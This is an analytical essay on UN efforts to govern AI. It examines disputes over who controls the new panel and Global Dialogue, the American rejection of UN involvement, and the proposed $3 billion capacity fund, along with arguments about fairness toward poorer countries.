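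Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Lynch in April 2024 that he saw an attempt to concentrate governance functions within the Secretary-General's own office. He was talking about the draft Compact, not the advisory body's report. In October he wrote that UN institutions in Geneva generally accept submissions and statements from civil society, whereas in New York groups have less access to diplomats, struggle to get speaking slots and need a member state as a partner to hold an event. During the Compact consultations, non-governmental speakers had two minutes each before the chairs cut them off, and the chairs closed one session early while people were still waiting to speak.

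Since the chairs were diplomats from member states, that last episode is better evidence of governments crowding out other participants than of the Secretariat gathering power. Both complaints concern New York, because governments set the rules of access there and the Secretary-General's staff work there, but a remedy for one would not necessarily help with the other. Moving the office to Geneva, for example, could improve access without making the office more accountable.

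The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI responded to each worry in its final report. It wanted to keep the AI office small by borrowing staff and drawing first on existing resources. It suggested splitting each session of the policy dialogue into one part led by member states on national approaches and another for contributions from stakeholders, "in particular, technology companies and civil society representatives". It also defended talking to unfriendly governments, arguing that exchanges between "non-likeminded countries" could prepare them to cooperate on safety standards and in a global crisis, which a meeting of allies could not do.

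These answers are only partly convincing. A small office can still narrow access if it arranges the meetings and decides whom to consult, so its size does not answer Global Partners Digital's objection. A reserved session lets civil society speak but gives it no part in the decision. But Global Partners Digital overstated how much the office would take over. The advisory body wanted the office to support the other mechanisms, not to run them all. It proposed an independent governing structure for the global fund and suggested that a UN agency such as the Commission on International Trade Law start the work on the data framework.

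In the Compact, governments asked instead for an office with a broader digital remit, and for details of its structure, location, mandate renewal and staffing, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. The General Assembly approved the office on 24 December 2024, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, and the technology envoy's office became the new office.

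Komaitis had reviewed the Secretary-General's plan a week earlier. It called for about 20 staff, a budget of $6–10 million for 2025 and 2026, headquarters in New York and a limited presence in Geneva. Global Partners Digital had been right about the location. Komaitis noted that the planned functions, which included running policy dialogues and following up the Compact, resembled those of the "Digital Cooperation Forum" Guterres had proposed in 2023, which governments and internet groups had rejected. He also objected that the Secretary-General had treated the office's work as ongoing, although governments had asked how its mandate would come up for renewal.

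Komaitis was most worried about accountability. He wrote that member states would have very little control over the office once it existed. That claim is too strong, because the General Assembly approves UN budgets and had to approve the office's. His complaint is more convincing when applied to everyone other than member states. The Internet Governance Forum has a multistakeholder advisory group, and Komaitis found nothing similar in the plan for the office. He suggested that the forum's community should check the office's performance.

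### China, Russia and the European Union

On 19 September 2024, the day the final report appeared, the Chinese government set out its position for the summit that would adopt the Compact. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China* (2024) supported the UN as "the main channel in global AI governance". It also called for the Compact to start intergovernmental negotiations on AI as well as a dialogue, and backed an international AI agency under the UN. China was therefore asking for a stronger UN role than the advisory body, which had not recommended negotiations and had decided against an agency.

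The phrase "main channel" is about which forum should deal with AI and leaves open who should decide within it. China was clearer on that in April 2024, when one of its diplomats told the opening session of the Compact talks that the process "should be member state-driven and based on consensus", Lynch reported. China has kept to this position. Its vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in September 2025 that China supported a central role for the UN and welcomed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations transcript. Another Chinese envoy repeated the "main channel" wording in Vienna in April 2026, Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reported.

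The European Union also supports the UN bodies but describes them differently. At the launch of the dialogue, it called the UN "an appropriate forum" for dealing with new technologies and welcomed the dialogue as a "multi-stakeholder space" (European Union, 2025). This wording leaves room for other forums and participants, and it shows that a government can want the UN involved without wanting states to run everything.

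Developing countries often side with China on the role of states, but for their own reasons. When the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, the Group of 77 (2025) said it had sought to keep both under "a strong intergovernmental framework" and wanted AI rules to uphold national sovereignty. A month later, the group welcomed the dialogue as a platform for governments, academia, companies and civil society. A country with no large AI company and few well-funded campaign groups gains little when stakeholders are given seats, but it has a vote at the UN like every other member. Zinovieva similarly argued that campaign groups from the Global South often need Western help to take part in global forums.

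Russia's objection to the Compact was the opposite of Komaitis's. In *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*, Vershinin told the September 2024 summit that Russia wanted the UN to play a central coordinating role but would distance itself from the consensus on the Compact. He said the Compact's faults included attempts to put non-governmental entities "on an equal footing" with governments in decisions about technology. Komaitis thought that governments had negotiated the Compact for themselves. The two men were partly discussing different things, since Komaitis was mostly describing the negotiations, which diplomats controlled, while Vershinin was objecting to the wording, which promises other participants a role.

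Authoritarian governments did not get what they wanted in the Compact. Russia proposed an amendment against UN intervention in states' internal affairs, but by Zinovieva's count only six countries supported it: Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria. China was not among them. Komaitis called China one of the few winners because it had used the negotiations to promote its ideas and coordinate with the Group of 77, but he conceded that the Compact did not adopt its model. CEPA, which had published Alexander's warning in the summer, later published a more favourable article. *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China* describes the inclusion of human rights law as a core principle as a victory for the Western approach.

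The worry about future influence is more reasonable. By December 2025 the Russian foreign ministry was giving "special attention" to the new panel and dialogue as it planned how to defend its approach to AI, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). Both bodies give Russia and China regular opportunities to argue for state control, though every other government has regular opportunities to answer them there.

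### The American claim that AI is not the UN's business

The Biden administration had argued mainly that new UN bodies would duplicate existing ones. Under President Trump, American officials said the UN should not govern AI at all. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Less than a month earlier, the Assembly had created the panel and the dialogue by consensus, with no American vote against.

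The next day the United States stayed away from the launch of the dialogue, but two of its largest technology companies took part. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Microsoft's president called for closing the gaps in capacity between countries, and Meta urged other governments to follow the American AI Action Plan. The companies had their own reasons to attend, including their reputations and new business. The multistakeholder format allowed them to speak at a meeting that their government was boycotting.

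American officials set out their reasons most fully on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, AP reported. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The remaining 72 members did not vote, so about three in five UN members voted for the panel.

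Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, objected that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and expertise, and that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". She said the United States would not hand authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection of the panel had not been transparent. The United States had earlier told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

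The charge of overreach does not fit the panel's powers. The panel summarises existing research in "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both bodies. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered to the panel's chairs in June, said that the panel would not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. American officials could reply that advice often comes before rules, and that China had asked for intergovernmental negotiations. But starting such negotiations would need a separate resolution, which the United States could oppose.

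The argument about authoritarian influence is more plausible, though the panel's membership gives it limited support. The Assembly allowed at most two members of any nationality. China and the United States each have two, and Russia has Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation. All members serve in a personal capacity, but the EU noted in June that many have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest. A member who works for a state institute or an AI company may find it hard to ignore the views of that government or company.

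The complaint about transparency also has some merit. Guterres said the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by ITU, UNESCO and his digital office. He then sent the Assembly a list with one name for each seat, so a government that disliked one of them had to oppose the whole list, abstain or accept it. Ukraine abstained because of Neznamov.

The Trump administration appeals to sovereignty to argue that the UN should leave AI alone. China, Russia and the Group of 77 also appeal to sovereignty, but they argue that states should control what the UN does about AI. Neither position gives civil society more of a say.

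CSIS also attributed the American position to the beliefs that international rules would slow innovation and that the United States could shape global practice by exporting its technology and standards. Kratsios had also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation". The administration's position broke with that of Trump's first term, when the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI.

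An American boycott can damage the UN bodies even if the reasons for it are weak. The CSIS analysis concluded that the boycott substantially reduced the dialogue's relevance in the near term, because global governance means little without the leading developer of AI. Axios (2025) wrote that the boycott might also leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

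Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi AI summit eight days after the vote, telling delegates that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June 2026 the State Department's position was more qualified. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. He said it had not yet decided how, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

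In the autumn the administration turned to direct talks with China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

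The UN panel and dialogue could not have dealt with that subject, because the Assembly had limited both to non-military uses. Talks between two governments can also move faster than talks among 193. But all three worries about authority apply in some form to bilateral talks, which leave out civil society and every other country, concentrate decisions in two capitals, and make an authoritarian government one of the two parties. American officials have the advantage in such talks that nothing can happen without their consent, whereas they can lose a vote in the General Assembly.

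### Who decides in the panel and the dialogue

The August 2025 resolution makes it possible to check the earlier fears against the rules that governments adopted.

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of non-governmental participants |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing 40 panel members | The Secretary-General, after an open call | Experts can apply; the Secretary-General also considers governments' nominations |
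| Appointing the panel | The General Assembly | None |
| Writing the panel's reports | The 40 members | The panel may consult outside experts informally |
| Naming two co-chairs for each dialogue | The President of the General Assembly | None |
| Choosing the dialogue's main topics and drafting its summary | The co-chairs | They can take part in the plenary meeting |
| Agreeing "common understandings" on priorities, at the second dialogue | Governments, in consultations led by the co-chairs | The co-chairs take their contributions into account |
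| Deciding whether both bodies continue | The General Assembly, in the session that opens in 2027 | None specified |

Governments, or people they appoint, make most of these decisions, so the worry about crowding out is correct about formal authority. The final report called the dialogue "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder", which hid the fact that others can join the discussion but only governments negotiate its outcome. So far, however, governments have little to decide. The dialogue lasts up to two days a year, and its first result is a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

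The Secretariat has less power than Alexander feared. It cannot write the panel's reports or choose the dialogue's chairs, and the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" by drawing on the wider UN system. Its main power is over the list of panel members. CSIS had expected the selection to show whether states or independent experts had more influence. The Assembly accepted all 40 of the Secretary-General's names, so his office and the agencies that reviewed the candidates had the most influence over that decision.

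### Civil society in the negotiations and in Geneva

Groups outside government had a limited part in writing these rules. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which took eight months. Outside groups could comment on drafts, as the International Chamber of Commerce and CCIA did, but delegations settled the text. The final resolution confines the panel to existing research, as the business groups had asked, but the advisory body's report had already suggested this.

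Preparations for the first Global Dialogue were more open. Diana Mosquera (2026), in *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes*, counted more than 1,500 contributions over six months of regional, thematic and online consultations. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, found that civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions, more than half of which came from Asia and Africa. The organisers also asked participants how the dialogue should work and what it could add to existing forums. This was a clear improvement on the two-minute slots of 2024, although Aneja and Gupta could not tell how much the suggestions would affect the outcome.

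Access to the meeting itself, in Geneva in July 2026, was narrower. Non-governmental groups needed accreditation, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. This rule shut out independent researchers and campaigners without an organisation. Mosquera, who runs the Latin American organisation Diversa, spoke on a panel in a session with heads of state and ministers, but she thought the richest exchanges often took place at side events, where people could work together in small groups.

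Five civil society coalitions reviewed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, for trying to involve different groups, but found that direct engagement between governments and other participants "remained limited" and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. They asked for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and for a way to contribute without travelling to the meeting or being called on to speak. They also asked the organisers to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead.

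The coalitions have an interest in wider access, so they would probably have asked for more of it after almost any meeting. But their requests are practical, which suggests that the problems in Geneva had as much to do with travel, money and organisation as with governments wanting to keep others out. A group with the right to speak may still be absent because its representative cannot get a visa. Mosquera asked for funding, documents well in advance and regional consultations between meetings, which would help such groups more than a formal promise of inclusion.

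Aneja and Gupta wrote that even a fully open dialogue could not make a company or a government do anything, because the UN had given it no authority to enforce commitments. They wanted the dialogue to work towards obligations such as mandatory disclosure by frontier AI companies. This would make the American objection more serious, since a forum that led to binding duties would have some of the authority that Kratsios said he rejected. Civil society would also have more reason to care who decides, since at present it can lose little by being left out of a non-binding summary.

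The second dialogue will show more directly whether the worries about New York are justified, because it meets there in 2027 and its co-chairs must seek the "common understandings" between governments. The five coalitions have asked the co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum first and consult other groups there on the agenda.

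## The objections about money and fairness

Governments agreed on how to appoint the scientific panel and run the dialogue, but nobody agreed to pay for the global fund for AI. Some critics thought the fund was premature. Others thought a fund of this size would leave the main causes of inequality in place. Both could be right, since a fund can be too small to change much and still need more money than donors are willing to give.

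### The size of the fund

In its briefing of 25 March 2024, the advisory body asked for $10 billion to start the fund. Lynch found that a draft of the Global Digital Compact dated 1 April set a target of $100 million, a hundredth of that amount. The fund in the draft would also have covered emerging technologies other than AI.

American officials had called new funds premature in their confidential paper that spring. Chris Lu, the US ambassador who oversaw his country's negotiations on the Compact, added that the multilateral development banks were already investing heavily to connect people without internet access. Both objections are to setting up another channel for aid and, as Lynch reports them, not to the $10 billion figure.

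By September the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had dropped the figure and wrote only of "a relatively modest fund". It said it would be unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to acquire. The fund would instead put "a floor under the AI divide" by providing a minimum for countries that could not get what they needed in other ways.

The governments that adopted the Compact that month promised no money of their own. In the paragraph on AI training and resources, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces, they called for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". They also asked Guterres for voluntary financing options that would complement existing UN funds.

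UN Secretary-General Guterres reintroduced a funding figure in July 2025, when his *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

The table shows each sum divided by 118, the number of countries that the advisory body counted as left out. It also shows each sum divided by $70 million, the price that, according to the advisory body, a company in the Global South paid for a three-month training run of a large language model on rented computers.

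| Date | Source of the figure | Sum | Per country (118) | Training runs at $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Advisory body's briefing | $10 billion | $85 million | 143 |
| April 2024 | Draft Compact | $100 million | $0.8 million | 1 |
| September 2024 | Final report | "Relatively modest" | – | – |
| September 2024 | Adopted Compact | No figure | – | – |
| July 2025 | Guterres's financing report | $1–3 billion | $8–25 million | 14–43 |
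| February 2026 | Guterres in New Delhi | $3 billion | $25 million | 43 |

### What $3 billion would buy

Neither divisor fits the fund's purpose exactly. The figure of 118 counts governments that had stayed outside certain agreements, whether or not they are poor. Guterres wanted to start with the countries least prepared for AI, most of them in the UN's categories of least developed, landlocked developing and small island developing states. If the 92 countries in those categories shared $3 billion equally, each would receive about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years, the longest period Guterres envisaged for the first phase.

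The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the fund to pay for small and medium-sized models (such as one for training farmers in their own language), computers on which developers could adapt existing open models, and data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build. The fund would not pay for many large training runs. The UN Secretary-General described the goal as a "minimum irreducible" capacity, made up of some computing power and data, people with the skills to use them, and models that others have already trained. Each country would also need a national AI strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024.

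$25 million goes much further in work of this kind than in training a frontier model. But Guterres did not say how many countries the first $1–3 billion would cover, or what the minimum would cost in a typical country. Without those figures, nobody can check whether the sum is the right amount for the work.

The $70 million example comes from a footnote in which the advisory body added that owning the chips would have cost many times less than renting them. This is plausible only if the owner uses the chips for years and counts only a small share of their price towards the one run. The lower cost of owning is still a reason for countries to share computers, because a small country with a single project would leave its own idle.

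All of these sums are small compared with what the largest technology companies spend. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending that year. Guterres's $3 billion is 0.4 per cent of that, or about a day and a half of their spending.

Guterres made a similar comparison in New Delhi, where he called the target less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion. But companies build data centres because they expect to earn the money back, whereas the fund would mostly give grants in countries where investors expect too little return. The industry could clearly afford the sum, but that gives no particular company a reason to pay it.

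Donors also have to decide whether AI is a good use of aid. In August 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI surveyed more than 120 experts from 38 countries about AI's possible benefits. Among those who answered for lower-income countries, only 21 per cent thought AI was likely to bring major progress on the Sustainable Development Goals there within three years, and about four in ten thought such progress was at least ten years away. About two-thirds of respondents expected AI to do nothing to reduce inequality within or between countries over the next three years.

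The advisory body treated these results as a reason to spend, since the benefits would stay small unless poorer countries got what they lacked. A sceptical donor could conclude instead that electricity should come first. The body conceded that poorer countries cannot build AI capacity without reliable power and internet connections. It supported investment in both, but its list of uses for the fund included neither.

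### Who would pay

UN Secretary-General Guterres expected governments and foundations to provide most of the money, with development banks as partners. Because public budgets were tight, he also suggested several less common sources.

Guterres suggested that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Reaching his target of $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate. He cited the precedent of Unitaid, a health organisation that has raised more than $2.5 billion from a charge on airline tickets since 2006. That is less than his target, and it took nearly two decades. He also stressed that his version would be a donation and not a tax. Companies could therefore stop paying whenever they liked.

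Another option was to sell bonds, as donors did to pay for vaccines. In that scheme, governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds against them. The vaccine alliance Gavi received the money at once, which nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. Such bonds bring donations forward without adding to them, so the fund would still need governments willing to make long pledges. They also suit AI hardware less well than vaccines, because donors might still be repaying the bonds long after the chips had become obsolete.

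Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if it invested the same amount in AI. The country would then have to spend the savings on computers and training, even if its government thought clinics or schools were more urgent. Guterres wanted these debt swaps to follow nationally agreed priorities, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

His main model for distributing the money was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases grants as countries meet agreed targets. It has paid out more than $65 billion across over 100 countries since 2002, so a pooled fund can grow far beyond $3 billion. But AI capacity is harder to measure than the number of people receiving treatment, and a country could meet a target for installed computers without anyone making good use of them.

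The $3 billion was still a target when Guterres announced it, and the UN News account of his speech names no donors. At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, he listed capacity among four priorities for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In Shanghai later that month, he warned that AI could widen global inequality without international cooperation, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported.

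Funders outside the UN have announced larger sums. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). The pledge shows that a major donor will pay for the same general purpose, but not that it would pay through a UN fund. Early in 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, 20 times Guterres's target, and the EU launched €200 billion of investment in AI and related initiatives.

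The UN Secretary-General had already considered whether such money made a global fund unnecessary. He found that several announcements did not identify where the money would come from, and that many covered only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing from the recent announcements. This is a good argument for some form of global support, but a weaker one for a new fund, because he also warned that competing funds could duplicate one another's administration and expertise. To limit this duplication, he proposed a forum where donors would share their plans. The forum would cost much less than a fund and could operate even if the fund failed to raise its money.

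A much smaller UN fund gives some idea of what donors have been willing to pay the UN directly. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports commitments totalling $8.6 million as of March 2026, from donors including Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation. That money must cover public digital infrastructure and open-source software as well as AI governance. Guterres's target is about 350 times as large. Donors may give more for computers and training than for coordination, but the UN would be starting from a low base.

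### The cost of the panel and the dialogue

The panel and the dialogue need far less money than the fund. They rely on volunteer experts and on the UN's "existing resources", which means much of their cost is salaries that the UN system was already paying. The UN General Assembly also encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

The new AI bodies are clearly a small part of what the UN spends. The higher estimate of the digital office's planned budget is $10 million for 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year, compared with a UN regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. This is only a rough guide to the bodies' cost, because the office's work extends well beyond the panel and the dialogue, and the agencies' contributions come on top of its budget.

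They came when the UN was short of money, though. Member states owed it $760 million at the end of 2024, according to UN News (2025). By December 2025 they owed close to $1.6 billion, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025), and Guterres was proposing to cut 2,681 posts, almost 19 per cent of the total. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the budget the Assembly approved at the end of that month was $270 million smaller than the 2025 budget and largely followed his proposed reduction in posts.

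The United Nations nevertheless sought more resources for the digital office in its original budget proposal for 2026. A diplomat whose priorities faced cuts could fairly ask why this office should grow. The best answer is that the sums are small and that governments had asked for the panel and the dialogue. But relying on "existing resources" is harder when those resources are shrinking, because agencies that lose staff have fewer people to lend.

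Relying on donors instead can create conflicts of interest. The Digital Cooperation Fund is raising money for the panel and for the travel of a limited number of participants from developing countries. The Assembly's resolution allows private companies to contribute, so an AI company could help pay for a panel that assesses the effects of its products. Contributions have to be public, which would let critics see such a conflict but would not prevent it.

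At $3 billion, the proposed fund would be almost as large as the UN's regular budget for a year. Guterres wanted to raise the money separately from that budget, but many of the governments he would ask also pay for the UN.

### What the rich can refuse and the poor can demand

Scott Timcke (2024), in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*, made the fullest argument that the plan was too timid about inequality. Timcke, a senior research associate at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, published this response to the final report a week after it came out. Timcke praises the attempt to make a patchwork of rules coherent, because a patchwork favours powerful countries and companies that can navigate it.

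Timcke's question comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *Equality and Partiality*, Nagel argued that a legitimate political order must treat everyone impartially while respecting each person's reasonable concern for their own life and interests. These requirements conflict when some people are much richer than others, and Nagel thought we may not yet know how to satisfy both.

The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen described the difficulty in terms of sacrifice. Some sacrifices are so small that the rich could not reasonably refuse them, and others are so large that the poor could not reasonably demand them. Timcke argues that a fair agreement is possible when the two sides' reasonable claims meet or overlap, but may not be when there is a gap between them.

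Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rich could reasonably refuse a request for more than $10 billion, but not a smaller one. If the poor could reasonably reject any offer below $5 billion, every sum between $5 billion and $10 billion would be fair to both. If the poor could reasonably reject anything below $50 billion, no sum would be fair to both, even though neither side would be acting badly.

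Timcke thought AI governance faced a version of this problem. Countries broadly agree that they should all help shape the technology, but each has its own ambitions, and so do the companies. Strict rules may disadvantage some countries, and lax rules may make everyone less safe. Agreements are rare when inequality is this persistent, and even harder to reach when they decide who controls the near future.

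The test gives mixed results for the fund. Rich countries and companies would struggle to reject $3 billion as too great a burden, since it is little compared with what the largest companies spend. They could still refuse if they doubted that a UN fund would spend the money well. Poorer countries could accept the money as a start but reasonably reject it as a full settlement, since it would leave them far behind.

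Timcke does not say how large a fair settlement would be, and the philosophers offer no method for working it out. Extending the argument from people to countries and companies is also not simple. A government that contributes to the fund spends its taxpayers' money, and some of those taxpayers are poorer than the entrepreneurs abroad who would use the computers. Asking technology companies to pay, as Guterres did, partly avoids this problem.

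The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also justified the fund on grounds of fairness, but its standard differs from Timcke's. It wrote that advanced economies have a "duty" to help build capacity elsewhere, and compared this with helping poorer countries bear the costs of climate change. Its standard is a floor, which requires only that everyone has enough, no matter how much the richest have. The fund could meet that standard in full and still fail Timcke's standard of equality if the gap kept growing while the poorest improved.

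### Data centres, capital and control

The first of Timcke's more specific complaints was that the advisory body left out the physical basis of AI, including where data centres are, whose laws govern them and who directly controls them. Timcke doubted that appeals to shared values could settle these questions. A government that rents computing power abroad depends on a foreign company's terms and a foreign state's laws, even if all three have signed the same principles.

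The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did consider where computing power is located. It noted that only one African country hosted any of the 300 leading computing clusters, that two countries had half of the world's largest data centres, and that most developers reach computing power through cloud companies. But its remedies concerned access. It wanted countries to share computers across a network and companies to offer time on their machines at below-market prices. It made no recommendation about who should own the machines or which laws should apply to them, so Timcke was right on this point.

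UN Secretary-General Guterres moved a little closer to Timcke's position in 2025. He warned that countries without AI capacity could become mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of raw materials for it, and called local computing infrastructure a way to strengthen national autonomy. But he still thought the most practical start for the least prepared countries might be a small amount of local computing power and foreign cloud services. He also suggested that companies could provide cheap services "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". Such deals would also strengthen the companies' position in the countries they were helping.

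Timcke's second complaint was that the report "tiptoes around how capital is shaping" AI. This is only partly right. The advisory body wrote that AI's rapid development concentrates power and wealth globally, and that concentrating decisions in the technology sector could not be justified. It warned that investors would otherwise pursue profit even where this harmed others. It also reported that 74 per cent of the experts in its risk poll were concerned or very concerned about inequality arising from control of AI.

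The criticism applies better to the recommendations. The advisory body hoped that giving more people access to computers and testing tools would help reduce the power of a handful of companies, but it proposed nothing, such as taxes or changes to competition law, that would limit what those companies own or earn. Small models trained on shared computers may be very useful to farmers and clinics, but they are unlikely to threaten companies with budgets in the hundreds of billions.

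Timcke also found no concerted effort to direct investment towards the Global South. Taken literally, the criticism overlooks the fund and the capacity network, which the essay mentions. It is fairer as a comment on private investment, where most of the money is. The advisory body cited a McKinsey study of companies using AI for development goals, in which developing countries other than China received only 3 per cent of the private capital. The body proposed no way to change that share, and its fund would have worked alongside the private market.

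Guterres's later plan included ways to attract private money, such as using grants to reduce the risk for investors in local AI companies. He conceded that these would probably work only after a country had reached the minimum. This is a practical obstacle to Timcke's demand, because the countries that most need investment offer investors the lowest returns and so need donated money before private investors will lend to them.

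Poorer countries might receive aid to build AI infrastructure without gaining control over it. CSIS reports that at the UN in September 2025, Microsoft's president stressed the role of private companies in building this infrastructure, while Michael Kratsios of the White House offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. A country could gain data centres from either offer, but its control over them would depend on the contracts and on American law. Timcke wanted the advisory body to discuss these details.

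The advisory body also wrote that rich countries would benefit from "quality talent and data flows" in return for their support. Yet in its own survey, 61 per cent of the experts who rated the obstacles facing lower-income countries called the loss of trained people to other countries very important. If the fund trained engineers who then left, it could help the countries that paid for it more than those it was meant for.

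### A seat at the table and resources

Governments and researchers in the Global South have asked for a say in decisions about AI and for the means to build and use it. The UN has so far provided much more of the first, which costs less and does not require anyone to hand over money or technology.

Guterres said at the launch of the Global Dialogue that every country would now have "a seat at the table of AI", CSIS reported. In *UN AI Dialogue Launched to Shape Inclusive Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, AFICTA, an alliance of African technology industry groups, welcomed the dialogue as the first universal forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society could work out how to govern AI together. AFICTA hoped that the benefits of AI would be shared fairly, but a forum for discussion cannot ensure this by itself.

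When the Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, Iraq's delegate said on behalf of the Group of 77 that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its core priorities. He named "robust capacity-building and meaningful participation", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later, Iraq asked for the dialogue to take meaningful steps to narrow the gaps between countries in AI infrastructure and skills.

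The EU welcomed the same resolution but seemed to mean something else by capacity. Denmark, speaking for the bloc, said the panel and the dialogue would themselves build countries' capacity by spreading knowledge and experience. This is partly true, because an official who understands what an AI system can do will negotiate a better contract for one, but such knowledge does not give a university the computers it needs to adapt a model to a local language.

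Experts surveyed by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave more weight to resources than to governance. Asked what made it harder for lower-income countries to benefit from AI, 63 per cent rated poorer access to computing power very important, while 34 per cent gave that rating to the lack of international governance and common standards. About 70 people answered these questions, and they were experts rather than governments, so the result is only a rough guide to what poorer countries want. It does suggest that a seat in the dialogue would address a smaller problem for these countries than their poorer access to computing power.

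At the June 2026 briefing, Brazil backed both the UN's role and a network of training centres. Guterres had named his $3 billion target at the summit in New Delhi, the first in the series to take place in the Global South. He told delegates there that, without investment, many countries would be "logged out" of the age of AI. Hosting the summit gives India more influence over the agenda, but it would not relieve the shortage of computers in poorer countries.

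The advisory body listed the African Union among the organisations with their own AI initiatives, and the $60 billion fund announced at the Global AI Summit on Africa would give African countries a source of money outside the UN. If even a twentieth of that money arrives, it will match Guterres's target. The African fund's success would weaken the case for a global fund in Africa, but it would not help small island states in the Pacific or the Caribbean.

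China has appealed to poorer countries with both demands. Lynch reported that during the Compact negotiations it called for more funding for digital infrastructure and for developing countries to have full and equal access to AI technologies. At the Security Council in September 2025, its vice foreign minister also condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS took as a reference to American limits on technology exports. China has an obvious interest in ending those limits, but such barriers matter to other countries too, because a grant for computing power is of little use to a country that cannot import the chips.

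Taking part also costs money. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) describes many recent high-level meetings on AI, organised by the UN and by groups such as the G20, the G7 and BRICS. A rich country can send specialists to all of them, while a small foreign ministry may have one official covering every digital subject. The Assembly recognised the problem and asked donors to help representatives of developing countries travel to the dialogue, but it made that help voluntary too.

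## The objections from human rights and from the description of AI

Human rights organisations asked what the advisory body wanted governments to do once they met, because a country can attend every UN meeting on AI, and take money from the fund, without changing any of its laws. They distinguished cooperation, in which governments talk, share information or train each other's officials, from normative coordination, in which governments also align their rules with a shared standard.

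Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses someone a disability benefit. Officials may have learned through cooperation how another country tests such systems, but that gives the applicant no new right. The applicant can appeal if governments have agreed to let people ask an official to review an automated decision, and have changed their laws to match.

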